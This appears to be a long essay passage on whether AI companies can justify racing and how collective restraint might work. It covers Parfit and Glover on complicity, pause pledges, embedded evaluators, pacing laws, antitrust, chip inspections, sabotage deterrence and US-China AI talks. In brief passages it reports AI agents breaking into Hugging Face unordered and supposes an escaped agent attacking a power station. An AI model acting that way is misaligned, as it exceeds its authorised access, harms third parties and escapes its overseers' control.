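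He later withdrew this answer. In *What We Together Do*, an unfinished draft, Parfit (1988) argues that we never need to appeal to what people do together, because we can explain what is wrong with each act separately. A gunman who didn't know about the other had every reason to believe that he was killing someone. If the two planned it, each made it more likely that the other would fire. And if there is any chance that the other will hold fire, neither should shoot, because holding fire can't make things worse and may save a life. The remaining case is the one in which the gunmen had no agreement and each was certain that the other would shoot. Parfit no longer says that either gunman made the outcome worse in that case, though their motives may deserve blame.

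The later view is less satisfying, but it is more useful to a company because it makes the company consider how certain it is about its rivals. Parfit notes that the case changes if holding back requires a sacrifice, as it certainly does in AI. Even then, a small chance of influencing rivals may be enough to justify stopping. Suppose a company thinks there is a 1% chance that its stopping would lead all its rivals to stop, and that this would remove a 10% risk of human extinction. The expected gain is eight million lives, which would justify an enormous financial loss. An equal chance that stopping would put a much more reckless company in front could cancel the gain, so this doesn't prove that the company should stop. But a company that thinks its rivals would probably carry on has a much weaker excuse for continuing than one that is certain they would.

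### Clean hands

A consequentialist can accept the excuse when the facts support it, and Glover does. The scientist does no wrong by taking the job if his replacement would do the same work equally well and nothing else counts against taking it.

Many people think this overlooks the importance of his taking part. They would say that nobody should make nerve gas for a murderous government, however many other chemists are willing to. Glover discusses one form of this view, which he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle. The Russian novelist Solzhenitsyn said in his Nobel lecture that a brave person refuses to take part in a lie, even if the lie goes on to rule the world without his help.

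The philosopher Bernard Williams had a similar concern. In his example, a traveller arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot 20 captives. They offer to free 19 if he shoots the other one himself. Williams argued only that accepting isn't obviously right, because a person who treats his own moral revulsion as just another unpleasant feeling loses part of his integrity.

Glover replies that a person who refuses avoids doing wrong himself, but other people will probably suffer as a result. He compares this to a story in *The Brothers Karamazov*. A wicked woman is in a burning lake, and an angel tries to pull her out with an onion she once gave to a beggar. When other sinners grab hold of it too, she kicks them away, shouting that it is her onion, and it breaks. Glover also warns that revulsion can be a poor guide. An atheist brought up to go to church, for example,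 may feel guilty about staying in bed on Sunday. We can admire a person's loyalty to a principle and still think it led him to the wrong decision.

This is a strong reply to the traveller, because 19 more people would die if he refused. It is weak against a chemist with an exact replacement, because his refusal harms no one else. Similarly, if the world will be equally dangerous with or without an AI company, the company gives up little by staying out except its own profits and influence. So anyone who thinks complicity matters even a little has a reason to refuse in exactly the cases where it is true that others would build it anyway.

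AI companies usually claim more than that someone else would build it anyway. Altman's email and Anthropic's reasons for dropping its promise to pause both imply that taking part makes the outcome better. If Alder's presence lowers the total risk from 14% to 9.5%, as it does when only the winner matters, Alder is in the traveller's position and should worry about the onion. But then it needs good evidence that it is safer than the companies that would replace it. If that evidence is weak, it can't fall back on "someone else will", because being replaceable would show at most that it was doing no harm.

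### When everyone has the same excuse

Parfit collected cases in which each person does what is best for himself and everyone ends up worse off than if nobody had. A soldier is safer if he runs away, but more soldiers die if they all run than if none do. A commuter gets to work faster by car, but if everyone drives, they all arrive later than if they had all taken the bus. One extra driver might save himself a few minutes while delaying 1,000 other people by two seconds each. Each delay is too small to complain about, but together they add up to more than half an hour.

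Parfit thought such traps were most common in large groups, where one person's choice is unlikely to affect what most of the others do. He treated many cases involving nations and corporations differently, because when there are few parties, each may influence the rest. The selfish choice may then not be the best one even for the party that makes it. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and they watch each other closely, so each has little reason to assume that its rivals will carry on whatever it does.

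Developers who expect others to build it anyway may even be helping to make that true. Glover describes what he calls spirals, in which the number of people doing something affects how many others do it. When people lose confidence in a currency, fewer buy it, which reduces confidence further and drives away more buyers. Each person who stops buying is right that others will stop too, but also helps cause them to stop.

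The history of the AI companies looks a little like this. OpenAI's founders didn't want Google to control the technology. Some of OpenAI's staff left and founded Anthropic, and Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, later started xAI. Each founder could point to the companies that already existed, and each new company added to the list that later founders could cite.

Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, objects to using the race to justify doing very great harm to others or giving up on coordination. Rivals may be racing against their own interests, like cities racing to haul in wooden horses. If so, someone might be able to persuade them to stop.

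A self-fulfilling belief can still be true. A saver who keeps his money in a collapsing currency on principle will probably lose it, and a company that understands how the race began can't end it just by leaving. That the belief is self-fulfilling matters more for what company leaders say in public. A leader who announces that his rivals will never stop gives them a reason to expect that he won't stop either, which is uncomfortably close to what the gunmen do when they agree in advance that both will fire.

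Critics of consequentialism worry that if everyone accepted excuses of this kind, people would twist them to suit themselves, with disastrous results. Glover thinks most people are more sensible than that, but adds that a consequentialist could act on the excuse in secret if necessary. Secrecy might be acceptable for a chemist, but it is a bad rule for a company that asks the public to trust it with dangerous technology.

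### An employee, a company and a state

Even if a replacement does the same work, an employee's decision has other effects. Glover lists several in the case of the weapons scientist. If he refuses the job, he can look for more useful research, while the other applicants probably don't choose their work for its usefulness. His refusal may slightly lower the standing of weapons research among colleagues who respect him. He can also campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. He might instead take the job and work slowly on purpose, but he would have to deceive people every day, and it is hard to be dishonest at work without becoming dishonest elsewhere.

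Glover admits that these effects don't always settle the matter. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects may have little influence and a lot to lose. Few engineers at frontier AI companies fit that description, since most could find other well-paid work. Safety researchers have a harder choice, because a less careful person might replace them. They can also notice dangers from inside the company and report them, which is a good reason to stay only if they would actually do so.

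A company is more like Bertrand Russell than the obscure scientist. Glover mentions Russell as someone so prominent that his refusal to go along with others could have mattered enormously. Competitors, regulators and journalists would notice if a leading developer stopped because it thought its work was too dangerous. The developer could also use its engineers and computers for something else. A company that considers only the models its rivals would build ignores most of these effects, although they might still not outweigh the harm of leaving the field to others.

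Governments use the excuse too. Glover's example is Britain's sale of weapons to South Africa under apartheid. He thinks the natural reply, "What if everyone did that?", can lead to terrible decisions if it ignores what others will actually do. A state in a nuclear stand-off might disarm because the world would be better if every state did, and then be destroyed because it was the only one that had. A government responsible for its citizens' safety therefore has more reason than a company to take its rivals' behaviour into account.

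A government also has more power than a developer to change what other developers do. It can ban the work at home, so the excuse that others would build the AI anyway applies only to foreign developers. If the government uses that excuse without trying to negotiate with those developers' governments, it may be helping to keep the excuse true.

### What one careful party can still do

Fastening a seat belt is most of what a driver can do about one danger, but someone who can't remove a risk alone also has to influence other people's choices. Parfit divides the solutions into political ones, which make the harmful choice impossible or less rewarding, and psychological ones, which change what people want. The most important psychological changes are moral. For example, people might become more trustworthy or more reluctant to free-ride. These changes don't need policing, but Parfit notes that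 it is often easier to change a situation than to change people.

The obvious political step is to support rules that bind everyone. A company can do this and keep building, just as the resident who kept her $10 could vote for a subway tax without contradicting herself. People will suspect the company of hypocrisy, as Glover expected they would suspect a weapons scientist who campaigned against his own work. Backing a specific rule that would cost it money is a good way to answer that suspicion.

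A party can also make a conditional commitment. In Parfit's version, each person promises to make the better choice if all the others make the same promise, so nobody risks being the only one to hold back. This requires people who can communicate and who keep their word, and it gets harder as the group grows. Hassabis and Amodei came close at Davos when they spoke warmly of a pause that everyone joined, but neither of them promised anything. (How to write such a promise so that rivals can rely on it is a separate problem.)

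Disclosure depends less on others' cooperation. A company that publishes its accidents and failed safety tests helps its rivals avoid the same mistakes, even if they don't publish theirs. Publishing them also gives governments evidence for a rule. The company should be more careful about revealing how close it is to a powerful system, because in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams that knew how strong their rivals were often took more risks.

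Parfit recognised that a political solution is itself a public good, so everyone has a reason to leave the work of achieving it to others. To the objection that one person's support for a rule makes no difference either, he replies that a tiny chance of changing the outcome can matter when many people are affected. For example, he estimates that one vote in a large, closely contested American state has about a one in 100 million chance of deciding a presidential election, but the result affected some 200 million Americans when he was writing. Someone who cares about all of them should therefore vote if the better candidate would benefit the average American by more than half the burden that voting places on the voter.

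The same calculation applies to AI. Suppose that a citizen who writes to her representative has a one-in-100-million chance of getting a rule adopted, and that the rule would cut the risk of human extinction by one percentage point. On average, her letter would save 0.8 of a life, which is a lot for half an hour's work. Her own chance of survival would rise by only one in ten billion. She therefore won't write the letter out of self-interest, as she would fasten her seat belt, but a modest concern for other people should be enough to make her write it.

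These numbers are invented, and a badly designed rule could do harm. The chance would also be zero if the rule were certain to pass or certain to fail, and Glover accepts that a vote would then have no direct effect on the result. But support can matter before it is decisive, because a visibly growing campaign attracts people who would not have joined a hopeless one.

Fairness may give her a further reason. Glover thinks it is unfair to stand by while others push a car uphill, because they have to push harder, but he sees nothing unfair in not voting when one's party will win anyway. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a summary of his paper for students, answers that people who care about fairness think it is bad to leave the work to others even when this doesn't make that work harder.

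Her support is also harder to replace than an engineer's labour. An AI company will hire someone else if she turns down a job there, but nobody will write to her representative for her if she doesn't.

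## What could make restraint collective?

People who want AI developers to slow down together have proposed promises, inspections, laws, treaties and even threats of sabotage. These proposals deal with different obstacles. A promise may be enough for rivals who would stop if they trusted one another, but it won't restrain a developer that prefers to race whatever the others do.

### "We stop if they stop"

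A conditional commitment binds a company only if other named companies hold back too. In the stag hunt between Dogwood and Elm, each got 3 if both paused and −1.3 if both raced, but a company that paused alone got −2. Suppose they can sign an agreement that takes effect only if both sign. If Elm refuses, the agreement is void and Dogwood loses nothing by having signed. If Elm signs, both companies get 3 instead of −1.3. If Dogwood instead paused first and Elm didn't follow, Dogwood would get −2.

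The agreement would look just as attractive in the prisoner's dilemma, where it would raise each company's payoff from −0.2 to 3. But either company could then raise its own payoff from 3 to 3.75 by breaking the agreement. A trustworthy promise can solve a stag hunt, but a prisoner's dilemma also needs a penalty for breaking the promise, which here must exceed 0.75.

Hassabis came closest to such a promise at Davos, when he spoke of a pause that every competitor would join. Hindustan Times' *Safety vs speed* (2026) reports that he also wanted "a slightly slower pace" than he expected.

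A company can sincerely promise to pause if everyone else does, and never act on it. If every developer promises to pause once the others have paused, they can all race indefinitely without breaking their promises, because nobody goes first. The terms are also vague. "Everyone" might include DeepSeek, or a start-up that doesn't exist yet, and "pause" could refer to training, release or internal use.

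A promise that could start a pause would look more like this invented example: "If OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI publish the same promise by 1 March, we will not start any large training run between 1 April and 1 October, and outside inspectors will confirm this every week." Rivals would know what to do and by when, and the public would know which of them had refused.

A promise to delay only if every rival does too gives the least willing company a veto. A developer could instead promise a delay that grows with the number of rivals that join, perhaps two weeks for one and two months for four. This would limit what it could lose to a company that stayed out, but would also reduce the benefit.

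In July Hassabis proposed a way to decide when a slowdown should begin. He wants a US-led standards body modelled on FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). According to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*, developers would share new models with this body 30 days before launch, and if it found major risks, the leading companies could slow down together. This is more useful than waiting for everyone else to stop, because the same finding would start the slowdown for all of them. But a check before launch would come too late for an accident like the attack on Hugging Face, which began inside OpenAI.

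Amodei, by contrast, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and it is possible to build it safely. Only the first would disappear if everyone stopped. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi wants him to say plainly whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties, and presumes that he wouldn't. A clear answer would be valuable because Amodei's rivals can't tell whether he would stop if he trusted them or would rather keep going.

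### Evaluators inside the companies

Even a precise promise is worth little if a company can break it in secret. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed dealing with hidden progress by having every frontier developer take in embedded evaluators, outsiders from an organisation such as METR with permanent access much like an employee's. They would check whether the company was following its own safety rules, report incidents, and study both its training process and its finished models. He compares them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks.

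Anthropic committed itself to this in September without waiting for anyone, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Embedded evaluators are well placed to find out what a company is doing, including whether a big training run has started, which models are helping to design the next one, how much computing power goes to safety, and whether the company has concealed an accident. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that they can check practices "at the level of nuts and bolts". They are much less able to certify that a model is safe, because nobody has a reliable test for that. They also can't see anything at a company that refuses to admit them.

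A developer that wanted to cheat could keep evaluators away from the work that mattered. Even honest companies have shown some reluctance to give evaluators full access. Thezvi thinks they have let evaluators in but shown them less than an employee would see, because full access would expose valuable intellectual property. Evaluators who moved between rival companies might also leak secrets accidentally.

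These worries are serious, but a rival doesn't need to know much. An evaluator can confirm to OpenAI that Anthropic has not begun its next training run, and reveal nothing about how the model will work. The evaluator needs records of what the computers are doing, not the model's design. A company that refused even this check would give its rivals a good reason to distrust it.

The evaluators' independence is harder to protect, because an organisation that depends on a company's permission may hesitate to embarrass it. Bank supervisors can be blunter because the bank can't dismiss them. AI evaluators would need legal backing to be in the same position.

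### Agreeing on a speed

Once companies can check on one another, they still need to decide what to do together. Most proposals from 2026 involve pacing development rather than stopping it completely.

In July, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 of them have signed, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. The signatories ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research (research done by AI systems). They do not ask anyone to slow down yet, and signing does not commit their employers to anything.

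John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge". A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. This matters in a stag hunt because a hunter who wants the stag will still chase a rabbit if he thinks the others don't know what he wants. The signatures make it harder for any company to claim that its rivals see no need for restraint, but they do not show that any rival would accept a particular limit.

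Amodei's September essay set out three steps. First, companies would let embedded evaluators in. Developers in democratic countries would then agree, with help from their governments, on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when thousands of people asked for one, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous AI. Today's models can deceive people and attack computers, so there is more to study. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well.

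In November Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describe its five principles:

| Principle | What the law would do |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Make companies assess a new frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, as well as before release, and disclose serious incidents |
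| Testing and auditing | Have government agencies or licensed outsiders test models, and let regulators block training, internal use or release |
| Embedded evaluators | Require every frontier company to give them employee-like access |
| A speed limit on self-improvement | Make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors |
| Pacing | Let regulators block models that pass a threshold of capability without matching improvements in safety |

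The speed limit targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with no human involvement. Suppose AI became so good at research that each generation could build the next in ten days. A company could then go through 36 generations in a year. A 60-day wait after each one would reduce that to about five, and a 90-day wait to fewer than four. A company that took four months over each generation would slow down much less. The rule therefore has the greatest effect when progress is fastest, which is when people would most need time to study a model.

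A company could try to evade the rule by making many improvements, each too small to count, or by describing its work as safety research, which Amodei would exempt. Much of the rule's effect would depend on who decided these cases, which is one reason to have evaluators who can see the work.

The pacing principle has a more basic gap because Amodei doesn't propose any numbers for the thresholds and would leave them to a qualified agency. That could matter a great deal, since uncertainty about the threshold made cooperation collapse in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment. An agency could at least set a threshold that everyone knows, even if nobody can prove it is the right one.

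Anthropic has started to follow parts of the framework voluntarily by delaying its next model and testing a shorter waiting period. It also says it has fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, and it now trains and runs its most sensitive models on computers that few people can access. Amodei calls these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments, so rivals can't count on them lasting.

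If AI development slows down, some people will die of diseases that faster development would have cured. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But about 60 million people die each year from all causes, while cutting the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average. A year's delay that achieved this would be worth it even if AI could otherwise have prevented every death in that year. A delay that made nobody safer would only lead to more deaths, and so might one that went on long after the danger had passed.

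Others think pacing is far too timid. The Tribune's *Direction is correct* reports Senator Bernie Sanders's view that a driver racing towards a cliff should hit the brakes, not "just ease up on the gas pedal". He and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). If safety researchers need ten years, an extra 90 days per model will not be enough. Pacing is a good policy only if safety research can catch up with a slower industry, and if regulators will stop the industry when the research doesn't catch up.

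### When is a slowdown a cartel?

If Alder, Birch and Cedar agreed to release new models less often, they could spend less on research and keep charging for old ones. Their customers might reasonably call them a cartel. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, has no exception for companies worried about human extinction, and it prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade.

According to the law firm Holland & Knight, American courts treat some such agreements, including plain agreements between competitors to restrict output, as illegal per se, which means that the companies' reasons don't matter. Courts judge others by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. A promise to "collectively slow capability development" would face much more legal risk than a joint investment in safety research that let each company set its own timetable.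 A 1984 law on cooperative research provides only part of the protection a pacing agreement would need.

A good motive may not protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered a professional society's rule that stopped engineers from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. AI companies that agreed to slow down would be making a similar argument, that competing on speed endangers the public.

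A promise to slow down if named competitors do the same is the most useful kind of conditional commitment, but it may also be the riskiest legally. In 2004 the head of Valassis, which printed newspaper coupons, told investors that the company would stop fighting for its only rival's customers if the rival left Valassis's customers alone. The Federal Trade Commission treated this as an invitation to collude, and Valassis settled the case. A developer's promise to slow down would have the same form, although its purpose is very different.

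In June, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated and verified pause. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would need government mediation or a waiver. A promise from the current administration not to prosecute would help, but customers could still sue, and a later administration might reverse it. An exemption from Congress would give developers stronger legal protection.

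Antitrust law is an obstacle to a private agreement, but each company can still admit evaluators and publish its own safety rules. American law also generally protects competitors who jointly ask the government for a new law, even one that would restrict competition. If Congress then orders all of them to wait 90 days, complying does not make them a cartel.

### From promises to laws

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) The companies agreed to have internal safety controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

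The accord is a little like asking residents of the subway town for voluntary contributions. It may work if residents will contribute once they see others doing so, but a resident who wants to keep her $10 can give nothing and still ride the train. Amodei welcomes the accord's support for steps like embedded evaluators, but he thinks no one should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves, because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public. He wants compliance to be compulsory, as it is for aircraft and medicines.

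OpenAI has also asked for legislation. In June it published a blueprint for a federal framework that would write recent and pending state laws into national law, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). This weakens the claim that AI companies want no binding rules, but it doesn't prove that they would welcome a burdensome one, because companies that expect regulation anyway have an interest in shaping it.

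Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that such rules let established companies write the law and then "close the club" behind them. He also complains that Amodei, who says a great deal about controlling AI, says nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his remarks and takes its title from his verdict on the plan.

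A rule that covers only frontier companies wouldn't burden most start-ups, and for now it would cost Anthropic and OpenAI more than it would cost their smaller competitors. But it would burden a start-up that was about to become a frontier company. Congress could reduce this problem by basing the rules on what a model can do and paying for the required tests, though some of it would remain because any rule that makes frontier AI more expensive to build favours companies with more money.

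Le Pogam's worry about officials is at least as serious. A regulator who can block a model could use that power to reward the president's friends or to obtain the model for the government's use. Amodei proposes that regulators act under clear procedures. Companies should also be able to appeal to a court, and the regulator should have to publish its reasons. But without a regulator, the head of whichever company was ahead would hold great power over AI, and most people have no vote on who that is.

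Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum standard that states can exceed, and he doesn't want a company to escape liability for harm just because it obeyed the regulations. Both measures would give the public some protection if the federal regulator is weak.

A law can still fail if companies treat it as paperwork. Thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy a California law but treats a separate one as its real policy, and he suspects that a less willing company could easily produce a useless risk report. The rules most likely to work are therefore those an inspector can check without trusting the company's own account, such as a required 90-day wait.

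### Chips, inspectors and treaties

American legislation can't make Chinese companies slow down. Amodei says that leading American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a long American slowdown could put China in front. A treaty could bind both countries if each could tell whether the other was obeying it.

Inspectors would probably begin with chips, because a model's code is much easier to hide. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of advanced chips, and a handful of companies make them and the machines that produce them. The data centres that house the chips can use as much electricity as a city, so they are hard to hide from satellites and power companies.

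In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit worked out how inspectors might use this. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. Developers would keep records of each training run, and inspectors would check the snapshots from a sample of chips against those records. Governments would also track chips from the factory onwards, so that no one could build up a secret stock.

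The sample could be surprisingly small. Suppose that a country has declared a million chips and secretly uses 20,000 of them, or 2%, for a forbidden run. If inspectors check 150 chips at random, and every chip in the run carries evidence of it, their chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.98^150

or about 95%. But they would have no chance of finding chips that the country had never declared, and they might miss a run that used old chips or better methods that needed fewer of them.

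The worse it would be to pause alone, the more reliable inspections must be. In the stag hunt, Dogwood should pause if it is at least 58% sure that Elm is pausing too. Suppose it starts out 50% sure, and inspections catch nine cheats out of ten and never accuse an honest party. If they find nothing, Dogwood can be about 91% sure that Elm is pausing. That is more than enough for the original game, but not for the harsher version, where falling behind would be a disaster and Dogwood must be 95% sure. Inspections would then have to catch about 19 cheats out of 20.

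The obvious objection to a treaty is that someone might cheat, and good inspections may not be enough for a country that expects to be at the mercy of a successful cheater. Most countries have less to fear from being deceived for a few weeks than for several years. A treaty is therefore easier to accept if it stops companies well short of a decisive weapon, because a cheater caught early would not yet have one.

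A treaty would also concentrate power. The United States and China could agree on rules that suited them and then control every other country's access to advanced chips. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty is similarly unequal, since it recognises only five nuclear-armed states. Most countries still joined it, and they received help with civilian nuclear power. An AI treaty could offer the rest of the world access to safe systems in return for accepting inspections. Without such an offer, other countries would have good reasons to refuse to join.

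The United States can impose export controls without China's agreement. If American companies are nine months ahead and a chip shortage sets China back another six, the companies could spend six more months on safety and keep their nine-month lead. At Davos, Amodei said that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, he would mainly be competing with Hassabis, and that he was "very confident" the two of them could work something out.

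The controls may make a treaty harder to get. By widening the American lead, they might make the United States more restrained but China less so, as the model by Roussel and colleagues implies. They also encourage China to make its own chips, which foreign inspectors would find harder to count. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, says China is ordering few of the Nvidia chips it can still buy and is probably many years behind with its own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If he is right about the delay, the controls could give the United States several years, but these would help secure a treaty only if it used them to negotiate.

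### The threat of sabotage

Fear of sabotage might restrain states that don't trust each other. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that if one great power tried to build an AI that could dominate the others, a rival would sabotage the project, perhaps by hacking the training run and, if that failed, by attacking the data centres or their power supply. Because each power can expect this, none should try. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

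The threat of sabotage makes racing less rewarding. In the prisoner's dilemma, Dogwood gets 3.75 by racing alone and 3 if both pause. If sabotage would leave Dogwood with nothing, a 20% chance of it is enough to cancel the advantage of racing. Elm doesn't have to trust Dogwood, but it must know what Dogwood is doing.

This could easily start a war. There is no agreed sign that an AI project has become a bid for dominance, whereas a missile launch is unmistakable. So a nervous government might attack an ordinary data centre, or attack too late. The project might also be beyond the reach of hackers and missiles, or spread across several places.

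Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to reduce these dangers by saying in advance what would provoke them, keeping data centres away from cities, and starting with the least violent forms of sabotage. They also argue that states should prepare for sabotage because they will have the means and motive to sabotage each other anyway. This last point is fair, but it makes their paper more convincing as a warning than as a plan, since a government could accept it and still prefer a treaty with inspectors who can say that nothing is wrong.

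A threat to retaliate against sabotage is also very dangerous if the victim can't tell sabotage from an accident. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone ordering the attack. If an escaped American agent did the same to a Chinese power station, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether the break-in was an accident or sabotage.

### Washington and Beijing

The two governments have begun to deal with that problem. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September, they announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Their descriptions, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly the same, except that the White House calls the subject super intelligence and Beijing calls it AI.

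Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger for a warning was an AI agent breaking into computers in either country (*US, China plan AI incident channel*). Both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents and then agree on which ones were serious enough to pass on. In mid-November, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

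That month, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to share their best methods of testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Sharing them would be a modest gain, because an American test that makes Chinese models safer also protects Americans.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should coordinate against the risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed to keep a person involved in any major military operation. Xinhua's report doesn't mention a military agreement. Trump told Fox News that both leaders want AI regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent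 Says*.

None of this limits how fast either country develops AI. The United States wants to talk to China about accidents while keeping its lead. Bessent called that lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, his government tightened the rules that keep Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States.

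China says it wants to cooperate on safety. It also objects to the controls, and its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington went further. Each government can point to the other's behaviour to support its suspicions. Beijing sees the United States trying to hold China back while talking about shared risks, and Washington sees China trying to catch up while talking about safety.

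Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks the September agreements may be close to the most the US-China relationship can support. He may be right about this year. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. A working incident channel would give the two sides some experience of telling each other unwelcome truths, though a treaty would require much more.

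### Could a few leaders settle it?

Katja Grace has asked why collective restraint should be so hard. Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei have all said that AI could be extremely dangerous. They are rich, clever and hugely influential, and they have done other things that people thought impossible. She suspects that if they really wanted to stop together, they could persuade the other people they needed and work out how to catch cheats. She doesn't think it's hopeless just because China's leader would have to be included, since he also has reasons not to want a disaster.

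Events in September give her some support. The four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within about nine hours of Amodei publishing his essay, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. They agreed in public even though the people involved had spent years feuding and, in one case, suing.

They had agreed on very little, though. Musk's contribution was three words long, and Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither he nor Altman endorsed Amodei's whole plan. Hassabis said the direction was right but the details needed work. Google then released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. These releases show how little a general endorsement restrains a company. They don't show that Hassabis was insincere, since nobody had agreed to delay anything.

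The leaders also have less freedom than their fame suggests. Hassabis works for Alphabet, Altman answers to a board, and Amodei's company now has public shareholders. Much of their power came from investors who expected rapid progress and could try to take that power back. Musk has more control over his company, but he also needs other people's money. Grace could fairly answer that investors' own lives are at risk too, and that Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced its delay.

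Grace claims that the four leaders could coordinate easily if they wished, but a deeper difficulty is that they may not wish to. Each could believe that his own company will probably win and will probably handle the technology safely, and so see a joint pause as a sacrifice rather than a rescue.

She seems largely right about the American companies. They have few decision-makers, evaluators already work in some of their offices, and their government has brought most of them together to sign something. She is less convincing about China. The leaders already talked three times in 2026, and the remaining obstacle is giving each a way to know that the other has stopped.

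The four men could write to Congress together before they solve that, asking for permission to slow down and attaching the dates, the limits and the names of the inspectors they would accept. The letter would probably be lawful, and anyone who refused to sign it would have to explain why.
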